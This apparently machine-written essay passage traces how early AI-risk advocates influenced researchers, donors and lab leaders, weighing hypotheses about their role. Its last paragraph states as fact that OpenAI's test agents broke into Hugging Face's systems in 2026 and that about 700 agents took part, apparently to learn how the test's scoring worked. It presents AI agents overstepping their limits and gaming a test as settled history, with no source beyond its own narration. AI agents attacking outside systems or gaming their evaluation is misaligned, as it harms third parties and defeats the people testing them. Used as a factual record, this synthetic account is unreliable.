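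He warns that luck played a large part, and that the biggest single reason for neoliberalism's success may have been that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could pay to spread it. This matters for AI because the advocates made two claims with different financial consequences. They said that general AI would be enormously powerful, which investors could and did make money from, and that it would be very hard to make safe. Acting on the second claim required companies to be cautious, which costs money, so for a long time advocacy for it depended on a few donors. This difference may explain why the advocates' ideas helped to start laboratories years before they led to any rule that a laboratory had to follow.

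### Which hypothesis fits

For AI researchers up to 2015, the record fits the hypothesis that the advocates' work was necessary but could not succeed until conditions changed. The advocates made the same case for over ten years to little effect. After deep learning succeeded, researchers took up the case within about two years, largely through people who already knew the advocates. For donors and a few philosophers, the record better fits the hypothesis that advocacy was sufficient. Tallinn and Price were both persuaded by argument before there was any striking progress in AI.

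The hypothesis that the advocates shaped only the form that recognition of AI risk took is harder to dismiss, and over a longer period it could be right. Russell had asked the question by 1995 and Hibbard had published most of an answer by 2001, so others could have pursued the idea if they cared to. Without the advocates, Russell might have begun campaigning in 2016 or 2018, or Hinton in 2023, and historians would now be describing a worry that computer scientists had discovered for themselves. That worry would probably have had less to do with the distant future, and fewer people would have been working on it when ChatGPT appeared. The hypothesis would be more likely if Russell turned out to have planned his campaign before he read any of the advocates' work, and less likely if a letter showed that Bostrom or Tallinn had talked him into it.

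Events in 2026 had the same mixture of causes. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mostly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In September, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. The same month, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. The incidents explain the timing, but some of the people involved had earlier links to the first advocates. Amodei had joined GiveWell's first call with Tallinn about the Singularity Institute in 2011, and Altman had recommended Bostrom's book before he had a laboratory. The most obvious explanation of the attack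 also comes from the early advocates, since Yudkowsky and Omohundro had described programs that do damage in pursuit of an ordinary goal. The remedy has a different history. Yudkowsky argued against slowing AI down in 2001, and Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators within the companies most resembles the inspectors in Hibbard's 2003 draft, which Amodei may never have seen.
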